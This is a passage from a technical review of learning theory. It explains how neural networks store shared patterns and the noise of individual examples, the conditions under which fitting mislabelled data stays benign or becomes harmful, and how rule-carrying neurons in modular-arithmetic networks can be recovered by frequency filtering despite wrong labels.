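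The step-size explanation also weakens in higher dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) finds that networks trained with large steps can develop neurons with large weights that are active on very few examples, which it calls "neural shattering". The curvature is an average over the training set, so a neuron active on only a few points adds little to it, even if its weights are large. In one experiment, a network trained with large steps had a mean squared error of about 1.105, and adding an explicit penalty on large weights reduced it to about 0.055.

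They also prove that, in the worst case, the error of these stable solutions falls no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. In ten dimensions, halving the error could take about 45 times as much data. Large steps therefore limit how sharply a network can bend around individual points in one dimension, but in many dimensions they still allow neurons that fit only a few examples each.

The generalisation guarantees for stable solutions depend on how the inputs are arranged. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) prove that these guarantees get worse as the inputs concentrate near the surface of a sphere, where a half-space can easily separate a few points from the rest. When the inputs lie in a mixture of low-dimensional balls, the guarantees depend on the dimension of the balls, not on that of the whole space.

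## How one neuron stores both a shared pattern and an example's noise

When all inputs are at right angles to each other, everything a network learns from a training point is specific to that point, whereas neurons trained on well-separated classes or clusters mostly learn what the points have in common. Real inputs have both shared and specific features. Photographs of cats share ears and whiskers, for example, but each has its own background and lighting. Gradient descent builds a neuron's weights by adding up inputs, so the same neuron can learn both. To track the two separately, theorists use artificial data in which they know exactly which part of each input is shared.

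### A signal patch and a noise patch

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, build each input from two patches of $d$ numbers each, in random order. One patch is the signal $\hat y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector and $\hat y$ is the true class, $+1$ or $-1$. The other patch, $\xi$, consists of Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ and has nothing to do with the class. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, add wrong labels: the observed label $y$ equals $\hat y$ with probability $1-p$ and is flipped with probability $p$. ("Noise" below means the private patch of an input, and "flipped" refers to a wrong label.)

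The network is a small convolutional one. Each neuron, which these papers call a filter, applies the same input weights to both patches and adds the results. There are $m$ neurons with output weight $+1/m$ and $m$ with output weight $-1/m$, and training changes only the input weights. If $s_j$ is the sign of neuron $j$, the output is

$$h(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{2m}s_j\big[\max(0,\,w_j\cdot\hat y\mu)+\max(0,\,w_j\cdot\xi)\big].$$

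Every gradient step adds some multiple of $\mu$ and some multiple of each training example's noise patch $\xi_i$ to $w_j$. So at any time during training,

$$w_j=w_j(0)+s_j\gamma_j\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{ji}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

Cao and colleagues call this the *signal-noise decomposition*. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ measures how much of the shared pattern neuron $j$ has learned, and $\rho_{ji}$ measures how much of example $i$'s noise it has learned. All the coefficients start at zero. Because the signal and noise vectors are divided by their squared lengths, $\gamma_j$ is roughly the neuron's response to the signal of its own class, and $\rho_{ji}$ is roughly $w_j\cdot\xi_i$. Both approximations require small starting weights and nearly orthogonal noise patches.

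### How the two coefficients grow

For the logistic loss, the error at example $i$ is $e_i=1/(1+e^{y_ih(x_i)})$. It equals $\frac12$ when the output is zero and approaches 0 as the network becomes confident of the observed label. One gradient step changes the weights by

$$\frac{\eta s_j}{nm}\Big[\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot\xi_i>0}e_i\,y_i\,\xi_i+\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot\hat y_i\mu>0}e_i\,y_i\hat y_i\,\mu\Big].$$

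Comparing this with the decomposition gives the change in each coefficient:

$$\Delta\gamma_j=\frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot\hat y_i\mu>0}e_i\,y_i\hat y_i,\qquad \Delta\rho_{ji}=\frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|^2}{nm}\,e_i\,s_jy_i\ \text{ if } w_j\cdot\xi_i>0,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Many examples contribute to the signal coefficient $\gamma_j$ at once. The product $y_i\hat y_i$ is $+1$ for a correct label and $-1$ for a flipped one, so flipped examples subtract from the coefficient while correctly labelled ones add to it. If 5 of 50 examples in a class have flipped labels and all the errors are equal, the net contribution is $45 - 5 = 40$ times that of one correctly labelled example. The coefficient would shrink only if the flipped examples had much larger errors than the others.

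Only example $i$ contributes to $\rho_{ji}$. If its label matches the neuron's sign, the coefficient grows while the neuron is active on the noise patch. If the signs differ, the coefficient becomes slightly negative and the neuron soon becomes inactive on the patch.

Kou and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two examples' errors stays below a constant throughout training. An example with a larger error gets larger increases in its own noise coefficients, which brings its error back towards the others. If $p$ is small, the flipped examples therefore never gain enough influence to reverse the learning of the signal.

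The noise patches play much the same role as the orthonormal inputs in the earlier theory, but here no neuron outgrows the others in fitting an example. Because the output weights are fixed, a neuron's components grow by similar amounts at each step, whatever the neuron's size. Kou and colleagues show that, with high probability, at least 40% of the neurons whose sign matches an example's label start active on its noise patch and stay active. Each neuron starts active on the noise patches of at least an eighth of all the examples with matching labels, so it stores the shared signal along with traces of many individual examples.

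### How the network fits a flipped label

Let $\bar\rho_i$ be the average of $\rho_{ji}$ over the $m$ neurons whose sign matches the observed label $y_i$, and let $\bar\gamma$ be the average signal coefficient of the neurons for the example's true class. Up to small errors,

$$y_ih(x_i)\approx\bar\rho_i+\bar\gamma\ \text{ for a correct label},\qquad y_ih(x_i)\approx\bar\rho_i-\bar\gamma\ \text{ for a flipped label.}$$

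Suppose an example's true class is $+1$ but its label is $-1$. Its signal patch activates the positive neurons and raises the output. Its noise patch activates about half of the negative neurons, whose components along $\xi_i$ grow at every step and lower the output. The network fits the wrong label once $\bar\rho_i$ exceeds $\bar\gamma$, without having to unlearn the signal. No other input contains $\xi_i$, so this change has almost no effect on other inputs.

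### The conditions for benign and harmful overfitting

Whether this storage harms predictions depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, which is roughly the length of the signal patch divided by the length of the noise patch. Cao et al. and Kou et al. both prove that the training loss becomes arbitrarily small whether or not the network predicts well, but they find different thresholds for predicting well. In the table below, $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $T^*$ is the maximum number of steps, and $C$, $C_1$ and $C_3$ are unspecified constants. The conditions in the first column hold up to logarithmic factors.

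| | Cao and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's output | $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$ | $\max(0,z)$ |
| Flipped labels | none | probability $p\le 1/C$ |
| Noise patch | Gaussian, at right angles to $\mu$ | Gaussian |
| Dimension | $d\gtrsim m^{\max(2,\,4/(q-2))}\,n^{\max(4,\,(2q-2)/(q-2))}$ | $d\ge C\max\{n\lVert\mu\rVert^2\sigma^{-2}\log T^*,\ n^2\log(nm/\delta)(\log T^*)^2\}$ |
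| Examples and width | $n$ and $m$ at least a power of $\log d$ | $n\ge C\log(m/\delta)$, $m\ge C\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Signal | no separate condition | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2\ge C\sigma^2\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Starting weights | $\alpha$ between $n/\sqrt d$ and $m^{-2/(q-2)}n^{-\max(1,\,1/(q-2))}$, both times $\min\{1/(\sigma\sqrt d),\,1/\lVert\mu\rVert\}$ | $\alpha\le 1/\big(C\max\{\sigma d/\sqrt n,\ \lVert\mu\rVert\sqrt{\log(m/\delta)}\}\big)$ |
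| Step size | $\eta\lesssim\min\{1/\lVert\mu\rVert^2,\ 1/(\sigma^2d)\}$ | $\eta\le 1/\big(C\max\{\sigma^2d^{3/2}/(n^2m\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)}),\ \sigma^2d/n\}\big)$ |
| Benign if | $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q\gtrsim 1$ | $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4\ge C_1\sigma^4d$ |
| Harmful if | $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q\lesssim 1$ | $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4\le C_3\sigma^4d$ |

Cao and colleagues show that the test loss is at most $6\epsilon+e^{-n^2}$ in the benign case, where $\epsilon$ is the training loss, and stays at a constant level in the harmful case. Kou and colleagues show that the test error is at most $p+\exp(-n\|\mu\|^4/(C_2\sigma^4d))$ in the benign case, where $C_2$ is another constant, and at least $p+0.1$ in the harmful case. The labels of new examples are also flipped with probability $p$, so no classifier can have an error below $p$.

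Cao and colleagues' threshold comes from comparing how quickly a neuron learns the signal and the noise. With $q>2$, a neuron's response grows faster the larger it already is. The response to the signal starts at about $\alpha\|\mu\|$ and becomes large after a time proportional to $1/(\alpha^{q-2}\|\mu\|^q)$. The response to a single noise patch starts at about $\alpha\sigma\sqrt d$ but grows from only one example's error, so it takes a time proportional to $n/(\alpha^{q-2}(\sigma\sqrt d)^q)$. The signal is faster when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q>1$. The network then fits all the examples through the signal, and the noise coefficients stay tiny. This is hardly overfitting, since every label is correct and the network has learned the rule.

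With ordinary ReLU neurons, the signal and noise coefficients grow together. Kou and colleagues prove that the signal coefficient $\gamma_j$ remains of order $\text{SNR}^2$ times the sum of the neuron's positive noise coefficients. If these have typical size $\rho$, then $\gamma_j$ is of order $n\rho\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. The assumption on $d$ makes $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ small, so the signal coefficient is smaller than the noise coefficients even in the benign case.

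Predictions can still be good because a new example has a new noise patch. That patch's overlap with each stored $\xi_i$ is random, of relative size $1/\sqrt d$, so about $n$ such overlaps add up to only $\rho\sqrt{n/d}$. The signal exceeds this when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2 > \sqrt{n/d}$. Squaring both sides gives Kou and colleagues' condition, $n\|\mu\|^4>\sigma^4d$, up to constants.

### One case on each side of the threshold

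When $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, a noise patch has length about 1,000. Suppose there are $n=100$ examples, 10% of them with flipped labels, and that the network is wide, the starting weights are negligible and the errors are equal. Then, in the units of $\rho$, an active neuron has a noise coefficient of 1 for each example with a matching label and a signal coefficient of $40\|\mu\|^2/d$.

| | $\lVert\mu\rVert=20$ | $\lVert\mu\rVert=5$ |
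|---|---|---|
| $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/(\sigma^4d)$ | 16 | 0.0625 |
| Average signal coefficient $\bar\gamma$ | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Average own-noise coefficient $\bar\rho_i$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical effect of a new noise patch | ±0.0027 | ±0.0027 |

Both networks fit the flipped labels easily, since 0.5 far exceeds either signal coefficient. With the stronger signal, a new noise patch would need to have six times its typical effect to change the prediction, so the network almost always predicts the true class. With the weaker signal, the signal's effect is about 0.4 times the typical effect of the noise, so the network predicts the wrong class roughly 35% of the time. These estimates ignore the logarithmic factors in the assumptions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee either result because its constants are unspecified.

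In the benign case, the private noise contributes about 30 times as much as the shared signal to the fit of a correctly labelled training example. That example still isn't memorised in the leave-one-out sense, because the network would classify it correctly through the signal if we removed it from the training set. If we removed an example with a flipped label, the network would predict its true class instead of the wrong label. The noise coefficients are large for both examples, so we can't use their size to determine which labels the network could have predicted without training on those examples.

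Kou and colleagues tested their threshold with 20 examples, 10 neurons of each sign and 10% flipped labels, varying $d$ from 100 to 1,100 and $\|\mu\|$ from 1 to 11. With $d=100$ and $\|\mu\|=5$, which makes the ratio $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d)$ equal to 125, the test error reached the optimal 0.1 while the training loss approached zero. This run is outside the theorem's assumptions because $n^2=400$ exceeds $d$. Benign overfitting can therefore occur in fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

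### When the network first ignores the flipped labels

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of network with a stronger signal, so that $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is of constant order. The signal and noise coefficients then grow to similar sizes, and training has two stages.

In the first stage, the signal coefficients stay slightly larger than the noise coefficients. By the formula above, $\bar\rho_i-\bar\gamma$ is negative, so the network assigns every flipped example to its true class. At the end of this stage, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most $\log2$ and every flipped one has a loss of at least $\log2$. This supports stopping training early and discarding high-loss examples, two common ways of handling wrong labels. In the second stage, the correctly labelled examples have small errors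 and contribute little to training. The flipped examples still have large errors, so their noise coefficients keep growing until the network fits a constant fraction of the wrong labels.

A simulation with 100 examples, $d=2{,}000$ and 10% flipped labels followed this pattern. Accuracy on the flipped examples, measured against their wrong labels, fell to zero before rising. Han and colleagues saw the same fall and rise when they trained a deep convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped.

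They also prove that the test error stays above a constant after the second stage, but this result depends on an unusual test set, in which each input contains the noise patch of a training example with fresh noise added. This is meant to imitate incidental features that recur in real data. A test input built on a flipped example's noise therefore activates exactly the neurons that store the wrong label. With entirely fresh noise, the rough calculation above predicts very few errors, because the signal coefficient is as large as the noise coefficients. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with flipped labels had consistently lower test accuracy than one trained without them. This could be because incidental features recur in the test images, or because the network learned the shared pattern less well.

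### Three outcomes with the hinge loss

In all these results, the network eventually fits at least some of the flipped labels, but with a different loss it can leave all of them unfitted. George, Murray and colleagues (2023) used the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,h(x))$, in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*. Unlike with the logistic loss, an example stops contributing to the gradient once $y\,h(x)$ reaches 1.

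Their inputs have length 1 and add signal and noise together instead of placing them in separate patches:

$$x=\hat y\big(\sqrt s\,v+\sqrt{1-s}\,\nu\big).$$

Here $v$ is the shared direction, $\nu$ is a random direction at right angles to $v$, and $s$ is the signal strength. There are $n$ training points in each class, of which $k$ have flipped labels. The output weights are fixed at $+1$ and $-1$. The outcome depends on $s$, with $c$ and $C$ standing for constants that may differ from row to row:

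| Signal strength | Loss on correctly labelled points | Loss on flipped points | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s\le c/\sqrt{nd}$ | 0 | 0 | at least 1/8 |
| $C\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)/d}\le s\le c/n$ | 0 | 0 | at most $e^{-cds^2}$ |
| $c/n\le s\le c/k$ | 0 | 1 | at most $e^{-cds^2}$ |

The three theorems also require few flipped labels, small starting weights, small steps, and enough dimensions to make the noise directions nearly orthogonal. They don't cover the gap between the first two rows, which is about a factor of $\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. Harmful overfitting in the first row can happen even with no flipped labels. A perfect classifier exists at every positive $s$, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

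These limits are close to those for separate patches, with $\text{SNR}^2$ in place of $s$. Kou and colleagues' threshold is $\text{SNR}^2\approx1/\sqrt{nd}$, and their assumption on the dimension keeps $\text{SNR}^2$ below about $1/n$. Han and colleagues study the case where $\text{SNR}^2$ is at $1/n$.

When a flipped point $x_i$ contributes to the gradient of a neuron whose sign matches the wrong label, it raises $w_j\cdot x_i$ by $\eta$. Each correctly labelled point with that label has its signal in the opposite direction, so it lowers $w_j\cdot x_i$ by about $\eta s$. There are nearly $n$ such points, so if $ns$ is well above 1, they outweigh $x_i$ and the neuron becomes inactive on it. This is why the network stops fitting flipped points at $s\approx1/n$.

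The neurons for the point's true class start out active on it because of the signal. Once the correctly labelled points reach zero loss, they mostly stop contributing to the gradient, but the flipped point continues to lower these neurons' responses to it until they too become inactive. With no active neurons, the output at $x_i$ is exactly zero, so the network assigns the point to neither class. The point's loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. The upper limit $s\le c/k$ prevents the $k$ flipped points from also deactivating these neurons on the correctly labelled points.

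When $s$ is below $c/n$, each flipped point has at least one neuron with the matching sign that stays active on it throughout training. George and colleagues call such a neuron a carrier. A flipped point that lost all its carriers would stay unfitted.

### Clusters labelled by an XOR rule

A linear classifier would be enough for the models so far, since the class depends only on which side of a plane the signal lies. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies four clusters for which no linear classifier works. The clusters centred at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ have label $+1$, and those centred at $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$ have label $-1$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ have equal length and are at right angles. This is an XOR ("exclusive or") rule, under which opposite inputs belong to the same class. Each input is its cluster centre plus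 Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in $d$ dimensions, and a small fraction of the labels are flipped.

Xu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step, the network classifies every training example according to its observed label, even if that label was flipped, but does no better than chance on new examples. From a constant multiple of $n^{0.01}$ steps until at least $\sqrt n$ steps, it still fits all the training labels, and its error on correctly labelled new data is nearly zero. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. The main assumptions are that $\|\mu\|^2\ge Cn^{0.51}\sqrt d$ and $d\ge Cn^2\|\mu\|^2$, where $\|\mu\|$ is the common length of the centres, and that the initial weights are much smaller than the first update.

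After the first step, a neuron's weights are approximately

$$w_j\approx\frac{\eta a_j}{2n}\sum_{i:\,w_j(0)\cdot x_i>0}y_i\,x_i .$$

Each neuron starts active on a random half of the examples, so on average the positive neurons point along $v=\sum_iy_ix_i$ and the negative ones along $-v$. Because $\max(0,v\cdot x)-\max(0,-v\cdot x)=v\cdot x$, the network is nearly linear. It fits each training example $i$ because $v$ contains $y_ix_i$, whose dot product with $x_i$ is about $y_id$ and far outweighs all the other terms combined. But the clusters at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ nearly cancel in $v$, as do those at $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, so the network learns almost nothing of the rule.

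Generalisation comes from small chance imbalances in how many examples from opposite clusters activate a neuron. Suppose each cluster has 250 examples and no flipped labels. A positive neuron might start active on 130 examples near $\mu_1$ and 120 near $-\mu_1$. The difference of 10 examples moves its weights slightly towards $\mu_1$ at the first step, which is enough to make it active on all 250 examples near $\mu_1$. Near $-\mu_1$, it stays active only on the original 120, because it has stored their noise. The imbalance at the next step is therefore 130 instead of 10, and the neuron's component along $\mu_1$ grows quickly. Other positive neurons start with the opposite imbalance and turn towards $-\mu_1$.

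A positive neuron does not grow in this way along $\mu_2$, because examples labelled $-1$ push it away from themselves. If it leans towards either of their clusters, the examples in that cluster activate it and reverse the lean. Negative neurons behave the same way with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ swapped. Xu and colleagues prove that the average component of the positive neurons leaning towards $\mu_1$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the negative neurons' components along $\mu_1$ grow more slowly by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. In their simulations, the positive neurons' components along $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ had almost the same distribution after one step, but those along $\mu_1$ became much larger over the following steps.

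The neurons keep the noise of individual examples throughout training. For an example with a flipped label, each step adds a term of order $d$ through the example's own noise and at most about $n\|\mu\|^2$ through the signal. By assumption, $d$ is larger by a factor of at least $n$, so the network still fits the wrong labels while it learns the rule.

In this theorem, "fitting" the training points only requires the outputs to have the right sign. The step size is at most $1/(Cnd)$, so the outputs at the training points stay below about $n^{-1.5}$ even after $\sqrt n$ steps. With 1,000 examples, the loss would still be within 0.0001 of its starting value. The proof doesn't extend beyond $\sqrt n$ steps, because it relies on the errors on all examples staying almost equal.

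In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) train for longer, until the loss is as small as desired. They again use separate signal and noise patches, but an XOR rule labels the signal. Overfitting is again benign when $n\|\mu\|^4$ exceeds a constant times $\sigma^4d$, and the error is again suboptimal when it is below a smaller constant times the same quantity. So the labelling rule can be non-linear without changing how the threshold depends on the data, at least when the signals of the two classes are not too similar. Their theorem describes the end of training and doesn't establish an early period of fitting at chance accuracy.

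Whether a network first fits its training points or generalises also depends on the strength of the signal. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, which used the same four clusters but a stronger signal, in the form of longer centre vectors. In the earlier work, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on correctly labelled test data while its training error was still close to the fraction of flipped labels, so it learned the rule before it fitted the mislabelled points.

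### Are the noise patches nearly orthogonal?

Storing one example's noise is harmless to the others only if the noise patches hardly overlap. For Gaussian patches, Kou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair satisfies

$$|\xi_i\cdot\xi_k|\le2\sigma^2\sqrt{d\log(6n^2/\delta)},$$

while the squared lengths lie between $\sigma^2d/2$ and $3\sigma^2d/2$. In the worked case with 100 examples and a million dimensions, taking $\delta=0.01$, no overlap exceeds about 0.8% of the typical squared length, and a typical overlap is 0.1%.

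But the overlaps can add up. If all 99 other patches had the maximum overlap with $\xi_i$ and the same sign, they would contribute about 0.8 times as much as the neuron's own coefficient for that example. The proofs require $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$ to rule out such cases. If the signs were random, the total would be only about 0.01 times that coefficient. A dimension well above $n$ might therefore be enough in practice, which fits Kou and colleagues' successful run with 20 examples in 100 dimensions.

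CIFAR-10 fails even this weaker requirement, since it has far more training images than pixel values per image. If the private parts of its images were Gaussian, the random overlaps would add up to about four times an example's own coefficient. The decomposition also isn't unique, because more than $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so many different sets of coefficients give the same weights. We could still define $\rho_{ji}$ by adding up the updates from example $i$ during training, but we couldn't recover it from the trained neuron's weights.

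Xu and colleagues report that overfitting in Frei and colleagues' earlier experiments was less benign when the dimension was small relative to the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues similarly found tempered overfitting when they held the dimension fixed and added data. George and colleagues describe the near-orthogonality assumption as restrictive and say that relaxing it is a priority for future work.

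The noise in real data may also have structure. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) let the noise patch have different correlations in each class. If noise patches are more alike within a class than across classes, storing them helps the network classify some new examples with similar noise. What looks like noise specific to one example is then partly a weaker shared pattern. The theorem defines the examples that benefit as those whose noise already produces an unusually strong response from the trained neurons of the right class, so some of the benefit is built into the definition.

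The proof still requires the individual patches to be nearly orthogonal. If the noise varies equally in only $r$ of the $d$ directions, then $r$, not just $d$, must be at least of order $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Adding pixels to an image therefore doesn't help unless the new pixels vary independently of the old ones, and neighbouring pixels in photographs rarely do.

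## A rule and its exceptions in the same neurons: arithmetic with wrong labels

In the last section's models, the shared pattern and the private noise were easy to tell apart because theorists had built each input from the two. Researchers can make a similar distinction in ordinary networks trained on arithmetic modulo a prime number $P$, because they know both the rule and the form it takes in the weights. Adding modulo $P$ means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by $P$. With $P=113$, $100+50$ gives 37. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and chooses one of 113 answers, so the task is a table of 12,769 pairs. Researchers train on part of the table and test on the rest.

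The input is a list of $2P$ entries, all zero except for two 1s, one marking the first number and one marking the second. Nothing in this list indicates that 5 is next to 6. Two different pairs that share their first or second number always have different answers, so copying the answer from such a training pair is always wrong. A network that does well on the held-out pairs has therefore almost certainly learned the rule. As before, it can fit a random answer only by memorising it.

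Networks often fit the part of the table they are trained on long before they can complete the rest. Power and colleagues first reported this effect, called grokking, in 2022. Test accuracy starts near chance, as with the XOR clusters, but here it can stay that low for thousands of steps before rising abruptly to almost 100%. In modular addition, grokking often depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 80% of the table with 10% of the training labels wrong. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training label but got the test pairs wrong. With a decay of 0.0001, it generalised while still fitting nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones. With 0.0005, it generalised and stopped fitting the wrong labels, and with 0.001 it failed to learn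 at all.

### What a neuron that carries the rule looks like

In these networks, each neuron has one input weight $u_a$ for each possible first number, one input weight $v_b$ for each possible second number, and one output weight $w_c$ for each possible answer. For the pair $(a,b)$, it adds $w_c\,\phi(u_a+v_b)$ to the score of answer $c$, where $\phi$ is the activation function, usually ReLU. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

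If we plot the weights of a rule-carrying neuron against the numbers 0 to $P-1$, we see three waves of the same frequency:

$$u_a=\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega a}{P}+\varphi_a\Big),\quad v_b=\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega b}{P}+\varphi_b\Big),\quad w_c=\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega c}{P}+\varphi_c\Big),\quad \varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c .$$

The frequency $\omega$ is the number of full cycles between 0 and $P$, and the phases $\varphi$ set where each wave starts.

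The reason this works is easiest to see when $\phi$ squares its input, as in the derivation by Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*. The square of $u_a+v_b$ contains the product $2u_av_b$, and a product of two cosines is a sum of cosines, one of which has the angle $2\pi\omega(a+b)/P+\varphi_a+\varphi_b$. Multiplying this by $w_c$ gives, among other terms,

$$\tfrac12\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega(a+b-c)}{P}\Big).$$

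The phases have cancelled because $\varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c$. This term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, whatever the neuron's frequency. The other terms still contain phases, which differ from neuron to neuron, so they average out over many neurons. For $P=113$, adding up $\cos(2\pi\omega(a+b-c)/P)$ over the 56 distinct frequencies gives 56 at the correct answer and $-0.5$ at every other answer.

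Nobody has an exact formula for what ReLU networks learn, but Wang and colleagues prove that weights of this form also solve the task with ReLU if there are enough neurons. Each neuron then adds about 0.135 to the correct answer's score on average. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.48 for this contribution, so a single neuron is very unreliable. Swaroop's hand-built networks for $P=97$ got 75% of the answers right with 128 such neurons and 99.99% with 512. The rule is therefore implemented by many neurons together and is not contained in any single one.

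Wang and colleagues also explain how a neuron comes to have a single frequency. They study small weights and a smooth activation function, for which the frequencies within a neuron develop almost independently. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be the sizes of one frequency in the neuron's three lists of weights. Once the phases are aligned,

$$\frac{dU}{dt}\approx C\,VW-\lambda U,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and the equations for $V$ and $W$ have the same form. Growth speeds up as the three sizes increase, so a frequency that starts slightly ahead soon dwarfs the others. The same dynamics pull the phases towards $\varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c$. If all of a neuron's frequencies start too small, weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

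In a test with $P=7$ and 50 neurons, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise concludes that the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron adopts. The equations don't strictly apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but Wang and colleagues saw the same matching of frequencies and phases in ReLU networks.

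### Recovering the rule from a network that gives wrong answers

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) looked for this structure in networks trained to fit many wrong labels. They used $P=113$ and randomly split the table into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. Their ReLU networks had between 17 and 4,097 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

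With 80% of the labels wrong, only about 1,280 of the 6,384 training pairs have the right label. But the wrong labels are spread over 112 possibilities, so among the training pairs with a given sum, about 20% have the correct answer and about 0.7% have each wrong one. The rule is therefore still by far the strongest regularity in the data.

As the networks got wider, test accuracy fell around the width at which they could just fit all the training labels, then rose again, a pattern known as double descent. Stronger weight decay moved the turning point to larger widths. Beyond that point, wider networks generalised at least as well as narrower ones, although they fitted all the wrong labels. ReLU networks trained with the most wrong labels still did badly on the test pairs.

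To find out whether these networks had failed to learn the rule or had learned it and obscured it, Liu and Lu filtered each neuron by frequency:

1. Decompose the neuron's output weights into waves with a Fourier transform and find the frequency with the largest magnitude.
2. Keep only that frequency in the output weights and in both lists of input weights.
3. Put everything that was removed into a second, residual neuron.
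4. Build one network from the filtered neurons and another from the residual neurons, and test them separately.

Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. The residual network still fitted most of the wrong labels but did poorly on the test pairs. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the parts of its weights that fitted the wrong labels overrode it.

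The filter forces every neuron into a shape known to solve the task, but the rule also depends on the phases, which the filter doesn't set. If $\varphi_a+\varphi_b-\varphi_c$ were random, the useful term would keep a random phase and average out with the rest. In Liu and Lu's trained networks, the phases approximately satisfied the phase rule, though less closely when there were more wrong labels.

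Swaroop's experiments support this. He trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the table for $P=97$, then rebuilt each network using only the dominant frequency and three phases of each neuron. He used square waves for the input weights, which matched his trained networks better than cosines. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.40% for the trained networks, which is worse than guessing, and 95.8% for the rebuilt ones. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights and concluded that it doesn't produce this accuracy by itself.

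He also rebuilt networks from the weights they had when they first reached 99% training accuracy. The original networks were still close to 0% accuracy on the held-out pairs, but the rebuilt ones already did substantially better. Part of the rule is therefore already in the weights while the network appears only to have memorised, so the abrupt rise in test accuracy during grokking can be misleading about when learning happens.

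In another experiment, Liu and Lu replaced $\max(0,x)$ with $\max(0,-x)$ after training, which makes each neuron active on exactly the pairs where it used to be inactive. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The rule survives because, in the cosine formula, reversing the sign of both input waves shifts $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$ by half a cycle each, so their sum shifts by a full cycle and still equals $\varphi_c$. The experiment indicates that fitting a wrong label, unlike following the rule, depends on which neurons are active on that pair.

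The filtered and residual networks don't add up to the original one, because $\max(0,s+t)$ generally differs from $\max(0,s)+\max(0,t)$. The filter also works only if we already know the rule's form. It partly worked on a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Keeping only the top 20 frequencies in its final layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

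### Sorting whole neurons into two groups

If some neurons carried the rule and others stored the wrong labels, we could recover the rule by deleting the second group, without splitting any neuron. Liu and Lu tried this with two scores. The first is the inverse participation ratio,

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_k|\tilde w_k|^4}{\big(\sum_k|\tilde w_k|^2\big)^2},$$

where $\tilde w$ is the Fourier transform of the output weights. It is 0.5 for a pure cosine and $1/113\approx0.009$ for weights spread evenly over all frequencies. The second score, strength, is an upper limit on what the neuron can add to any answer's score: its largest output weight in absolute value, multiplied by $\phi$ of the sum of the largest absolute input weights for the two numbers. Strength requires no knowledge of the rule.

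They ranked the neurons by one of the scores and added them one at a time from the top, measuring validation accuracy after each addition. The set with the highest accuracy became the rule group. To form the memory group, they added neurons from the bottom of the ranking until these alone fitted a chosen share of the wrong labels.

The two scores mostly agreed, and in wide enough networks the groups didn't overlap. With more wrong labels, the rule group was a smaller share of the network. Deleting the other neurons improved test accuracy, especially when there were few wrong labels, but much less than frequency filtering did. Filtering the rule group's neurons improved accuracy further, but it was still well below the accuracy from filtering the whole network.

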